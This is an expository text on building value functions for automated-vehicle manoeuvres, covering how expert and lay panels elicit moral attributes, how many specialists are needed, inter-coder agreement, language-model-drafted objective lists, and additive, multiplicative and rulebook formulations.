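The way a scenario is shown can also change the answers. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 103 people who saw black-and-white drawings with 101 who watched 3D animations of the same scenes. Both groups also read a text description, but no group had the text alone, so the study didn't test what pictures add to words. The people who saw the drawings may be largely the same as those in the rating study, since the two samples nearly match in size, age and scores.

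In the non-critical scenarios, participants who saw drawings rated damage to the car as the most relevant attribute, above physical harm (3.81 to 3.58), while those who watched animations rated physical harm highest (3.77 to 3.11). In the critical scenarios, the animation group gave more importance to a pedestrian's moral responsibility than the drawing group did (3.55 to 3.12).

Gros and colleagues conclude that animation makes people more concerned to minimise harm. The animation may instead have made harmless scenes look dangerous. When participants were asked whether the non-critical scenarios were critical, 60% of the drawing group's answers were correct, but only 50% of the animation group's. People who thought a collision was likely may have rated physical harm higher without caring more about it than the others did. The groups also took part about a year apart, and the two formats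 differed in colour, depth and detail as well as movement.

In the animation group, 65 of 101 people called the list of attributes complete, compared with 52 of 103 in the drawing group. Only eight people in each group proposed a relevant new attribute, so the animations did not help people find more. In the drawing group, 14 people thought something was missing but could not say what, and 16 suggested variations on attributes already on the list.

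By then each respondent had given more than 200 ratings of the same ten attributes, which is poor preparation for thinking of new ones. Organisers might do better to ask respondents to describe a manoeuvre that scores well on every listed attribute but still seems wrong, because someone who cannot name a missing attribute may still be able to describe a situation that reveals it.

### Interviews that began with an open question

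Suryana and colleagues instead began by asking specialists open questions. Of the 35 people they contacted, 18 took part: seven from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Their fields included motion planning, human behaviour, ethics, safety and law. The interviewer read each question aloud during a video call, showed it on a shared screen, and gave explanations only when asked.

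The first substantive question was "What should automated vehicles (AVs) consider when planning a manoeuvre?" The specialists gave a detailed example, then said which moral aspects the vehicle should consider and how these might affect its plan. They watched the video of the cyclist only after answering, then predicted what everyone would do next and gave reasons. Finally, they ranked the intentions of the passenger who wanted to be on time, the cyclist who wanted a safe gap, and the policymaker responsible for the double yellow lines.

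Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers to the first, general questions into 13 categories of reasons. Counting the specialists whom their summary cites for each category gives this picture:

| Reason | Specialists | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with other road users | 9 | Predict what pedestrians will do, and signal clearly |
| Safety | 8 | Leave extra room where the view is blocked |
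| Following the rules | 6 | Obey traffic signals |
| Fairness | 6 | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth |
| Social appropriateness | 5 | Avoid movements that feel threatening |
| Comfort | 4 | Avoid harsh braking |
| Efficiency | 3 | Avoid needless hesitation |
| Local custom | 2 | Give way as people in that place expect |
| Acceptance | 1 | Drive in a way that passengers will accept |
| Environmental impact | 1 | Keep traffic moving smoothly to cut emissions |
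| Continuous control | 1 | Keep watching the traffic, even on routine stretches |
| Driver readiness | 1 | Do not rely on the driver to stay alert |
| Handing over control | 1 | Warn the driver in good time |

These numbers show which attributes came to mind, not how important each one is. Ten specialists are not cited as mentioning safety, but they surely care about it. Using the counts as weights would make signalling more important than avoiding injury. In the ranking, by contrast, 12 of the 17 specialists who answered put the cyclist's safe gap first, and none put it last. None put the passenger's punctuality first.

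The list also depends on which specialists took part, because five of the 13 reasons came from only one specialist each. One of the five was environmental impact, which the lay respondents had found missing from the list based on medical ethics.

The video brought out points that the general questions had missed. In response to it, the specialists made five predictions that the driver would take over and raised the concern about stress on the cyclist. Before the video, only one specialist had mentioned handing over control, and comfort had mostly meant the passengers' comfort. A concrete scene can help people remember things, much as a list does.

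A scenario can also steer the specialists' answers. The description that came with the video, which Suryana and colleagues printed in an earlier version of the paper, mentions delay, legality and safety. At least five specialists then cited time or speed as a reason for overtaking, compared with three who had raised efficiency earlier. An organiser could test for this effect by telling only half the panel about the passenger's meeting.

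The three parties in the final ranking did not include drivers stuck behind the vehicle, although two specialists had worried about them in earlier answers. A structured question written before the interviews cannot include concerns that first come up in the open answers, so it is better to write the final list after reading them.

The specialists raised points that the lay study lacked, such as comfort and clear signalling. Their expertise may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different questions and scenarios. Isolating the effect of expertise would require asking both groups the same open question about the same cyclist scenario.

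### Turning free answers into attributes

An analyst has to turn interview transcripts into attributes, a process called coding. Suryana and colleagues divided the transcripts into statements and noted, for each one, the behaviour the specialist wanted and the reason for it. For example, "slow down near pedestrians" is a behaviour, and the safety of vulnerable road users is a reason for it. The reason is the part to keep for a value function, because the planner can then find the behaviour that serves it best, which on some roads may not be slowing down.

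They next sorted the reasons into four layers: moral and legal norms, plans for the whole trip, manoeuvres, and moment-to-moment control. The layers came from an existing theory about how automated systems should respond to human reasons. Within the layers, they grouped similar reasons into the 13 categories. When a specialist had not stated a reason outright, they inferred one from the context.

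A coder has to make choices that affect the final function. One specialist wanted passengers to be comfortable so that they would not take over the controls unnecessarily. A coder could file this under comfort or safety, but filing it under both might make the function count the same concern twice. The same specialist warned that lanes reserved for automated vehicles could shut some people out. This is a concern about fairness, but it belongs in a model for ranking policies because the way a vehicle passes a cyclist does not affect it. In the questionnaire study, someone had to decide that a remark about cities and country roads meant "environmental harm", though the respondent might have been thinking of the number of people nearby.

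To find out whether the coding depends on the coder, two people code the same statements separately and compare the results. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because they would agree on many statements by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of statements on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

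Suppose two coders read 100 statements and mark those that mention the cyclist's stress. Each marks 30. Both mark 20 of the statements and both leave 60 unmarked, so they agree on 80%. But they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Kappa can also be low because a topic is rare. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 statements, with no statement marked by both. They agree on 90% of the statements, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. An analyst should check how often the coders used a topic before rewriting its definition because of a low kappa.

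In the cyclist interviews, agreement between coders (kappa) reached 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical reasons (about manoeuvres). It was between 0.11 and 0.22 for strategic reasons (about the whole trip) and between 0.00 and 0.18 for operational reasons (about moment-to-moment control). Suryana and colleagues attribute the low agreement to ambiguous answers and overlapping categories, and the rarity of operational reasons may also have contributed. The coders discussed their differences until they agreed.

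These figures apply only to the four layers. The coders settled the 13 categories by discussion, and the paper reports no kappa for them, although somebody building a value function would use the categories rather than the layers. The coders' agreement does not show that a newcomer would sort the statements the same way. A better check is to give an outsider written definitions of the attributes and a sample of the statements, then calculate kappa for each attribute. The analyst can also ask each specialist to check the attributes drawn from their interview, which is especially useful where the reasons were inferred.

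### Lists written by language models

Language models can quickly draft a master list. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared such lists with objectives that experienced decision analysts had published for six problems. One problem came from the study of ethical and operational preferences in automated driving that supplied a general tree of objectives for such vehicles. For each problem, they gave GPT-4o Mini a one-sentence request and then a detailed one that explained what makes a good set of objectives. They each scored every list on nine qualities from 1 to 7, then agreed on joint scores, which at least one author from each original study reviewed.

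The individual objectives were mostly clear and measurable, but the lists as a whole were poor. The median score was 6.25 for being understandable, 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Most lists had 20 items, many of which mattered only as a means to something else on the list. The detailed request improved 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six.

For automated driving, the model produced 20 objectives for the short request and 15 for the detailed one. Neither list included speed or comfort, and both scored 2 for completeness. They did include objectives such as a short response time, which matters mainly because it prevents collisions. A function that weighted both response time and collisions would count part of the same benefit twice.

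The comparison favours the analysts because their published lists set the standard for completeness, so a model gets no credit for listing an important objective that they missed. Still, Keeney, who wrote one of the six original studies, judged the model's two lists for that problem better than most individuals could produce, though not good enough for a serious analysis. His judgment is consistent with the results for the students, who overlooked about half of their own objectives.

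The models that Simon and Siebert tried, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have long been superseded, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, which may well do better. An organiser can easily check by asking a current model for a list before the panel meets and comparing it with the lists that members write unaided. Simon and Siebert recommend using models for brainstorming and having a decision analyst revise the results. Members should not see the model's list until they have finished their own, for the same reason that they should not see each other's.

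## How many specialists are enough

The number of specialists a project needs depends on whether they are finding attributes or estimating weights. To find attributes, organisers need enough people that at least one of them names each attribute that matters. To estimate a weight, they need enough people that the average would not change much if different specialists had answered. The two tasks require different calculations, and adding people helps much more with finding attributes.

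### The chance that somebody names an attribute

Suppose each specialist, working alone, has the same chance *p* of naming a particular attribute. One specialist misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* specialists who answer independently all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them names it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is the same for every attribute, this is also the share of all attributes that the panel can expect to find. The first group of business students whom Bond and colleagues tested recalled 6.0 of the 13.6 objectives they ticked, which makes *p* about 0.44. Five such people could expect to find about 94% of the attributes (1 − 0.56⁵).

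But some attributes are much easier to think of than others. Suppose that half of them have a *p* of 0.75 and the other half a *p* of 0.13. The average is still 0.44, but the panel now finds less:

| Panel members | Found if *p* is always 0.44 | Easy half found | Hard half found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 75% | 88% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94% | 97% |

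Five people find almost all the attributes in the easy half, so a small panel misses almost only those in the hard half. The missed attributes may still be important, since the students often forgot objectives that they later ranked near the top.

An organiser can also use the formula to find how many specialists are needed for a 95% chance that at least one names a given attribute. The answer is five if half of all specialists would name it, 14 if one in five would, and 29 if one in ten would. If everyone in a profession overlooks the attribute, *p* is zero for that profession, and only people from outside it can name the attribute.

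### Twelve executives and 39 objectives

Keeney's interviews with executives about their own company show how this works with specialists. The disc-drive maker Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company, Seagate Software. Keeney interviewed 12 executives separately, for about an hour each. Each first talked freely about hopes and plans for the company. Keeney then raised topics they had barely touched, such as customers, shareholders and society, and later sent each of them a written list to correct.

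The 12 executives together named 39 specific objectives. Each named between 8 and 23, with an average of 14, or 36% of the combined list. Only one named more than half. When the executives saw the combined list, they agreed that it described what the company wanted to achieve.

Bond and colleagues report how many executives named each objective, so we can calculate how many objectives a smaller panel would have found. On average, five of the 12 executives would have produced about 34 of the 39 objectives, and eight would have produced about 37. Three objectives came from one executive each. One of these, being a good corporate citizen, was the only specific objective on the list that concerned society at large. Similarly, if only one specialist thinks of people outside the car, a panel choosing attributes for a vehicle could overlook the interests of cyclists or neighbours by leaving that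 specialist out.

The real total may be higher than 39, because the combined list can't include anything that all 12 executives forgot.

### Customers' needs and software faults

Market researchers face the same problem when they ask customers what they need from a product. Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, interviewed 30 potential buyers of coolers, picnic baskets and other food carriers, and drew 220 distinct needs from the transcripts. One need came up in 24 of the interviews, while 38 needs came up in only one interview each. On average, 20 of the customers would have supplied over 90% of the 220 needs.

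To estimate how many needs all 30 customers had missed, Griffin and Hauser fitted a curve that let *p* vary from one need to another. The average *p* was about 0.16, and the curve implied that the customers had named 89.8% of all needs. If *p* had been 0.16 for every need, they would have named 99.5%. On the fitted curve, reaching 95% would take about 55 interviews.

The pattern was similar for a second product, a piece of office equipment. On average, one interview revealed 33% of the 230 known needs, two revealed 51% and four revealed 72%. If every need had been equally likely to come up in an interview, two interviews would have revealed 55% and four 80%.

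The office-equipment researchers also ran group discussions. A two-hour group found 50% of the needs, about as many as two one-hour interviews. Griffin and Hauser point out that in a two-hour group of eight, each person speaks for about 15 minutes on average. Separate interviews therefore make better use of specialists' time for finding attributes.

The number of people who read the transcripts matters as well. Seven individuals or teams read the food-carrier interviews, and on average each found only 54% of the needs. The professional qualitative researcher was near the bottom of the range, and the teams of engineers were near the top. An organiser who interviews 20 specialists and gives the transcripts to one reader could miss nearly half of what they said.

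Software testers have used the discovery formula for decades. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which users or specialists looked for faults in a program's interface. The average *p* was 0.31, which means that five people would find 84% of the faults. This average led to the popular rule that five testers are enough. But *p* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 across the studies, so five people would find between 47% and 99% of the faults. In the study with the lowest *p*, 15 users of an office program found 145 faults, 76 of which troubled only one user each.

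Nielsen and Landauer also used early results to predict the total number of faults. Predictions from four people typically varied by 21% of the observed total, and predictions from six people by 9%. This shows only that the predictions agree with one another, and they could all be too low if some faults are much harder to find than others. Estimates of what a panel has missed depend heavily on the statistical model. In one survey, 63 people named 143 fabrics between them. One model gave a total of 210 fabrics, and another, which allowed for some fabrics being harder to recall, gave 753.

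### Saturation in interviews

The fabrics example comes from research on saturation, the point at which further interviews produce little new. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) reviewed 23 articles. Those that used real interviews mostly reported saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, particularly where the interviewees were similar and the research question was narrow. A panel of engineers, lawyers, cyclists and ethicists is more varied and its subject is broader, so it will probably need more interviews.

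Reported saturation points also depend on the definition of saturation. *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* examined 25 interviews and found that nine were enough to hear the full range of issues, but understanding those issues took 16 to 24. For a value function, nine specialists may be enough to identify "the cyclist's stress" as an attribute, but the organisers might need twice as many to learn whether it means fear of a close pass, of a car following behind, or both. They need to know this before they can choose a scale for the attribute.

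Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, looked back at five studies of patients and doctors, each with 30 to 70 interviews. The first 15 to 23 interviews covered 90% of the topics, but new topics kept appearing until the last interview or the few before it. The studies with more structured questions reached 90% sooner, probably because fixed questions give people fewer chances to raise new topics.

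Short answers can make a panel look complete when it isn't. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as birds, scary things or what mothers do. The median set would have needed 75 people before the next person added less than one new item. Counting only each person's first three answers reduced that median to 16.

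The shorter lists missed many common items. Weller and colleagues called an item common if at least a fifth of the first 20 people named it. Ten people's full lists covered 95% or more of the common items on nearly every topic, but with three answers each, they covered only 53% on average. The 95% figure is partly arithmetic, because if four of 20 people name an item, at least one of them will usually be among the first ten. The drop to 53% is more informative, because it comes from the same people answering the same questions. Pressing each specialist for a longer list is also cheaper than recruiting more specialists.

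### How shared errors shrink a panel

Once the list is complete, each panel member gives weights, which the organisers usually average. Averaging cancels errors that differ from member to member but not errors that members share, and specialists who trained together or read the same briefing probably share some.

Suppose each member's answer is the right weight plus an error, that the errors have variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The average of *n* answers then has variance

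σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent answers would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent members that the panel is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 19 | 19 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
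| Any number | no limit | under 10 | under 3.3 | under 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, five members are worth 2.3 independent ones, and the 19 researchers on the policy panel of Dubljevic and colleagues would be worth 3.0. No panel with this correlation, however large, could be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 3.3 independent members. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion for a more general model. They found that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low, and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly.

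The 0.3 is only an illustration, and organisers can't work out the real correlation from one panel's answers. An error that everyone shares moves all the answers in the same direction without adding to the spread between them, so a panel with a large shared error can look very precise. With 19 members and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error that an analyst would calculate from the spread is about a third of the true standard error.

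Lowering the correlation therefore helps more than adding members. Five people whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to 3.6 independent members, which is more than any number of people at 0.3 can provide. To lower it, organisers can recruit from different fields and through different contacts, and collect everyone's answers before any discussion. They can also question each member by more than one method. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that adding experts and adding methods can both improve accuracy, with diminishing returns to each. They studied estimates of statistical correlations, which are matters of fact, so the result may not carry over fully to weights.

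### What an error in a weight is

Unlike a collision rate, a weight has no true value that an estimate can miss by a definite amount. The formula is therefore meaningless for weights until the organisers say what they want the average to estimate.

One reasonable target is the average weight that all specialists in the chosen fields would give if they understood the question and had time to think. A panel can miss this target because members misread the question, for instance by treating the smallest gap in the model as a collision, or because of who happened to join. The errors are correlated if the question misleads everybody in the same way or if most members came through one person's contacts.

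Members may also disagree after careful thought. An engineer who gives legality a weight of 0.30 and an ethicist who gives it 0.10 may both have said exactly what they think. Their average of 0.20 isn't a more accurate estimate of something both were trying to measure.

If the organisers want to estimate the public's weights instead, any view that distinguishes specialists from the public counts as an error that nearly every panel member shares. This raises *r* and reduces the panel's effective size, even though its members and their answers are the same. Adding more specialists would make the estimate of specialists' opinions more precise but would not bring it closer to the public's opinions.

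The precision a panel needs also depends on how close the decision is. In the earlier cyclist example, the vehicle waits behind the cyclist if legality has a higher weight than delay, whose weight is 0.18. Suppose the errors in members' weights for legality have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the organisers want the average to be at least two standard errors from 0.18. If the average is 0.28, four independent members are enough. If it is 0.20, they need 100. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the standard error never falls below 0.055, so no panel would be large enough in either case.

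### Limits on discussion

A panel that meets in person also has to be small enough for a discussion. *Decision conferencing* describes the decision conference, a format used by Phillips, who co-wrote the British drug-harm study. A group of key people meets for two days with an impartial facilitator. They build a model of their views as they go and use it to think through the problem, and the facilitator encourages anyone uneasy about the result to speak up.

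The time available limits the size of such a group. Two days might provide 12 working hours, or 72 minutes for each of ten attributes. In a group of eight, each member could speak for nine minutes on each attribute. In a group of 20, each would have less than four minutes, which is very little time to explain why something makes them uneasy when they may not yet understand the reason themselves.

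Group size also affects who influences whom. Conversational Leadership's *Optimal group size* quotes experiments by Nicolas Fay and colleagues in which members of five-person groups held something like a dialogue and were influenced most by the people they spoke with. In groups of ten, the discussion was closer to a series of monologues, and the dominant speaker had the most influence. On a panel that is setting weights, a dominant speaker can lead members into the same error. A large panel can avoid this by having members give weights individually and discuss them in groups of about five.

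The Delphi method removes the limit on talking time. Members fill in questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually over several rounds. But the summary gives them a common point to move towards, so agreement in later rounds is weaker evidence than agreement in the first round.

Organisers can test how stable a small panel's average is by resampling. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) uses this method on interviews. A computer draws thousands of new panels of the same size at random from the existing members, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average for each. The earlier panel of seven engineers and five ethicists gave legality an average weight of 0.22, so the vehicle waits. In about 7% of the resampled panels, the average falls below 0.18 and the vehicle overtakes.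 For a Delphi panel, the first-round answers are the ones to resample, because members have influenced one another by the later rounds. Resampling can't detect an error that all the members share.

### When to stop

Guest and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping interviews. The analyst counts the themes in the first four interviews and stops when a later pair of consecutive interviews adds new themes equal to no more than 5% of that count. In their example, the first four interviews contain 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more (19%), interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%), so the analyst stops after eight.

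They tested the rule by resampling three sets of real interviews. In two of the sets, following the rule typically meant stopping after finding about 80% of the themes. In the third, which combined interviews with women from Kenya and South Africa, it meant stopping at between 62% and 71%. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a stricter rule by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers analyse an initial set of perhaps ten interviews and stop only after about three more in a row have added nothing new.

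Both rules depend on the order of the interviews, which is partly luck. The number of attributes that only one person named provides a check that doesn't. Such an attribute counts as new in the last interview only if the person who named it happened to come last. Averaged over every possible order, the last person therefore adds

(attributes that only one person named) / (number of people)

and the next person can be expected to add slightly less.

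| Study | People | Items that only one person named | New items from the last person, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate executives | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Cyclist interviews (Suryana and colleagues) | 18 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Food carriers | 30 | 38 | 1.3 |
| Office program | 15 | 76 | 5.1 |

By this measure, the interviews about the cyclist were close to complete, at least for the 13 broad categories. Another three or four specialists might have added one more category. The food-carrier interviews were further from complete, although they included more people, because Griffin and Hauser sorted the answers much more finely. The check is therefore useful only if the analyst divides the answers as finely as the value function will.

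An organiser could combine these checks into one procedure:

1. Decide how rare an attribute the panel must be able to catch. For one that a fifth of specialists would name, plan at least 14 separate interviews, with two or more people from each field.
2. Ask each person for a full list, and have at least two people read every transcript.
3. After the planned interviews, divide the number of attributes that only one person named by the number of people. If the result is above one third, continue, because three more interviews would probably reveal something new. If the most recent person from any field added an attribute, interview another from that field.
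4. Collect weights individually, before any discussion, and resample them. If the vehicle's choice changes in more than 5% of the resampled panels, add members, starting with fields that have few.
5. If the choice still changes after two rounds of additions, stop recruiting and publish the weight as unsettled, with the range of values that the members gave.

The 5% and the one third are conventions, and a project with more at stake could set them lower. The panel of engineers and ethicists narrowly fails the fourth step, at 7%. Doubling it to 14 engineers and ten ethicists with the same opinions would reduce the figure to 3%, enough to pass. The fourth step starts with the underrepresented fields because a panel can otherwise pass by recruiting more of the same kinds of specialists.

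## Turning a list of attributes into a value function

Interviews and questionnaires produce a list of attributes, many of which can't go straight into a value function. An analyst has to shorten the list, find a way to measure each remaining attribute, and choose a formula to combine the measurements. Each step can change which manoeuvre the vehicle picks, even before anyone has set a weight.

### Shortening the list

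*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an earlier version of the cyclist interview study, contains a table of the specialists' reasons that shows how mixed a raw list can be. An analyst might treat five of them like this:

| Reason from the interviews | What the analyst does with it |
|---|---|
| Follow traffic rules as a duty to society | Keeps it, as legality |
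| Behave like a predictable "good driver" | Drops it, because it matters mainly as a way to prevent collisions |
| Drive courteously, without threatening people, to gain their trust | Keeps the threat to the cyclist, and measures it by the gap |
| Keep traffic smooth to save fuel | Drops it here, because the three manoeuvres hardly differ in fuel |
| Designers have a duty to make vehicles safe | Drops it, because no manoeuvre affects it |

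To separate ends from means, the analyst asks why each item matters. If the answer is another item on the list, the first item is a means to it. Legality is hard to classify because people value it for different reasons. Some want the vehicle to obey the law because lawful driving is safer, but the function already counts that benefit under safety. Others think crossing a solid line is wrong even on an empty road, and only this view justifies a separate attribute for legality.

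Leaving a means on the list, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, can make a vehicle drive worse. Knox and colleagues cite the designers of a car in a racing game, who admitted that rewarding it for staying in the middle kept it from finding the best line. Unlike a trade between two ends, such as fuel and time, giving up an end for a means cannot improve the overall outcome.

The next step is to merge duplicates. A function might include both a penalty for collisions and the cost of repairs, which would count damage to the vehicle twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, and counting repairs only once.

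Finally, the analyst drops any attribute that doesn't differ between options in any situation the function will cover, since it adds the same amount to every total. But some effects appear only when many vehicles follow the same rule. *Autonomes Fahren*, a collection on automated driving, includes Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists and chooses the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. That choice reduces the expected harm in a single crash, but as a general policy it would discourage people from wearing helmets.

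### Finding a scale

Decision analysts distinguish three kinds of scale. A natural scale measures the attribute directly, as seconds measure delay. A constructed scale has levels written for the purpose, such as five descriptions of discomfort. A proxy scale measures something related, such as how sharply the car brakes. Proxies are convenient, but a planner can end up pursuing the proxy instead of the attribute. For example, a planner that scores comfort by how sharply the car brakes will avoid sharp braking even when the passengers would welcome it.

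Knox and colleagues tried to define scales for three attributes of driving and found problems with each. For progress, they considered the share of the route the vehicle has covered. But on that scale, a taxi service that always drops people halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others in advance, which they would much prefer. The value of being dropped somewhere also depends on whether the passenger is going out for, say, urgently needed medicine or a snack. They suggest that passengers could tell the vehicle when a trip is important.

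For legality, they considered the penalties for breaking the law. These come in different units, including fines, time in court and time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Penalties also leave out harm to other people, and adding that harm might count collisions twice. A scale based on expected penalties would also give almost no weight to an offence that nobody sees.

Passenger experience was the least clear of the three. Late braking can frighten passengers even when the car is in no danger, so collision figures miss part of their experience. Surveys could capture it, but they interrupt the ride and rely on self-reports. Knox and colleagues wonder whether recording repeat use of the service would be better, but they leave open exactly what a designer should measure.

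They also suggest measuring everything in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, and in 2020 it valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. Using money still requires value judgments, because somebody has to set a price on harms such as frightening a cyclist.

### Ranges, curves and scores

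For the cyclist example, suppose that the gap ranges from 0.5 to 2.0 metres and the delay from 0 to 60 seconds. Legality has two levels, lawful and unlawful, and comfort has a constructed scale. With 1 as the best level and 0 as the worst, the three manoeuvres score as follows:

| Manoeuvre | Gap | Legality | Delay | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overtake wide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
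| Overtake narrowly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Staying behind gets the top score for the gap because the car never passes the cyclist. The scale therefore doesn't measure the stress of having a car close behind, which several specialists mentioned. To include it, an analyst would need a second attribute or a broader scale.

Multiplying by the weights and adding gives these totals:

- Stay behind: *w*(gap) + *w*(legality) + 0.5*w*(comfort)
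- Overtake wide: *w*(gap) + *w*(delay) + *w*(comfort)
- Overtake narrowly: *w*(legality) + *w*(delay) + 0.8*w*(comfort)

The narrow pass scores higher than the wide one only if legality has more weight than the gap plus a fifth of comfort. It scores higher than staying behind only if delay plus three tenths of comfort has more weight than the gap. It would therefore rank first only if a panel cared more about a car crossing a line on an empty road than about the cyclist's clearance shrinking from 2.0 to 0.5 metres, and also cared more about a minute's delay and some loss of comfort than about that lost clearance. On any plausible weighting, at least one of the other two options scores higher.

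The choice between the other two depends on the weights, which the panel has yet to give. Staying behind wins if legality has more weight than delay plus half of comfort. (The earlier calculations with engineers and ethicists treated the two manoeuvres as equally comfortable, so only legality and delay mattered.)

These scores assume that staying behind delays the vehicle by the full 60 seconds. In the simulated encounter described at the start, the delay was 17 seconds. If each second counts equally, the score for delay rises from 0 to 0.72, and staying behind has the higher total score if the weight of legality is greater than 0.28 times the weight of delay plus half the weight of comfort. An analyst who instead shortened the range to 17 seconds would have to reduce the weight of delay by the same proportion, because the weight applies to the whole range.

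Intermediate levels need a value curve, a graph that gives each level a score between 0 and 1. The curve is probably not a straight line, because the first few extra centimetres of gap probably matter more to a cyclist than the last few. To find the curve's shape, the interviewer asks for the gap at which the improvement from 0.5 metres is worth as much as the remaining improvement to 2.0. If the answer is 0.9 metres, that gap scores 0.5. Joining the three points with straight lines then gives a gap of 1.25 metres a score of about 0.66, compared with 0.5 on a single straight line. The interviewer can divide each half again in the same way to get a smoother curve.

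### When adding the scores goes wrong

Adding scores works only if the attributes are preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-offs a person accepts between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. To test this, an interviewer can ask whether the person would accept a passing gap of 1.0 metres instead of 1.5 to save 20 seconds, first with the car passing at 20 kilometres an hour and then at 80. If the answer changes, the attributes are not preferentially independent.

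Somebody might well say yes at 20 and no at 80. In an additive function that includes speed as an attribute, the first answer means that

*w*(gap)*u*(1.0 m) + *w*(delay)*u*(0 s) + speed term > *w*(gap)*u*(1.5 m) + *w*(delay)*u*(20 s) + speed term

The speed term is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, and the function must give the same answer at 80 as at 20 whatever the weights and curves. Analysts usually fix this by redefining the attributes. They could replace gap and speed with the cyclist's risk of injury, or measure the gap against a minimum that rises with speed.

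Another option is to multiply. The multiplicative form that Keeney and Raiffa describe is

1 + *k*U = (1 + *kw*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kw*₂*u*₂)…

Here the weights need not add up to 1, and the analyst calculates the constant *k* so that the best possible outcome scores 1. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and progress 0.1. Then *k* is 5, and the formula becomes

U = 0.6 × safety + 0.1 × progress + 0.3 × safety × progress

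Completing the trip now adds 0.4 if nobody is hurt but only 0.1 if safety is at its worst.

The difference affects choices when the planner is uncertain about outcomes. Suppose one manoeuvre is equally likely to end safe and on time or harmful and late, and another is equally likely to end safe and late or harmful and on time. The odds of harm and of lateness are the same for both, so an additive function scores them equally. The multiplicative function gives the first 0.50 and the second 0.35, which suits someone who thinks arriving on time is worth little if somebody has been hurt.

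This form also has drawbacks. The weights are no longer shares of a total, so people find them harder to check. A single constant sets every interaction, so the analyst can't make progress depend on safety while leaving comfort independent of it. Multiplying also doesn't solve the problem of gap and speed, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the speed term cancels out again.

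A planner that multiplies by safety scores, as Mosaic does, cannot pick the least harmful path in an emergency if every path scores zero for safety.

### Strict priority and rulebooks

A strict priority order needs no weights. The planner compares the options on the most important attribute and moves to the next one only if they tie. In the cyclist example, the vehicle stays behind if the gap and legality are the top two attributes, in either order. It passes wide if the order is gap, delay, legality, and narrowly if the order is legality, delay, gap.

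The drawback is that no improvement in a lower-ranked attribute can make up for even a tiny loss in a higher-ranked one. A vehicle that ranks the gap and legality above delay would follow the cyclist for an hour as readily as for ten seconds. If the gap ranks first and has no upper limit, the vehicle would also accept any delay to widen it from 2.00 to 2.01 metres.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible version, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For example, a speed rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess, so that a car that must speed does so as little as possible. A clearance rule can score any gap above a chosen minimum as zero, which avoids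 the problem of the extra centimetre.

The rules are ordered by priority, but the order may be incomplete. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which applies rulebooks to vehicle control, one rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or have no defined relation to it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher rule. If the order is complete, this amounts to strict priority. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so the method can still involve weights within a rank.

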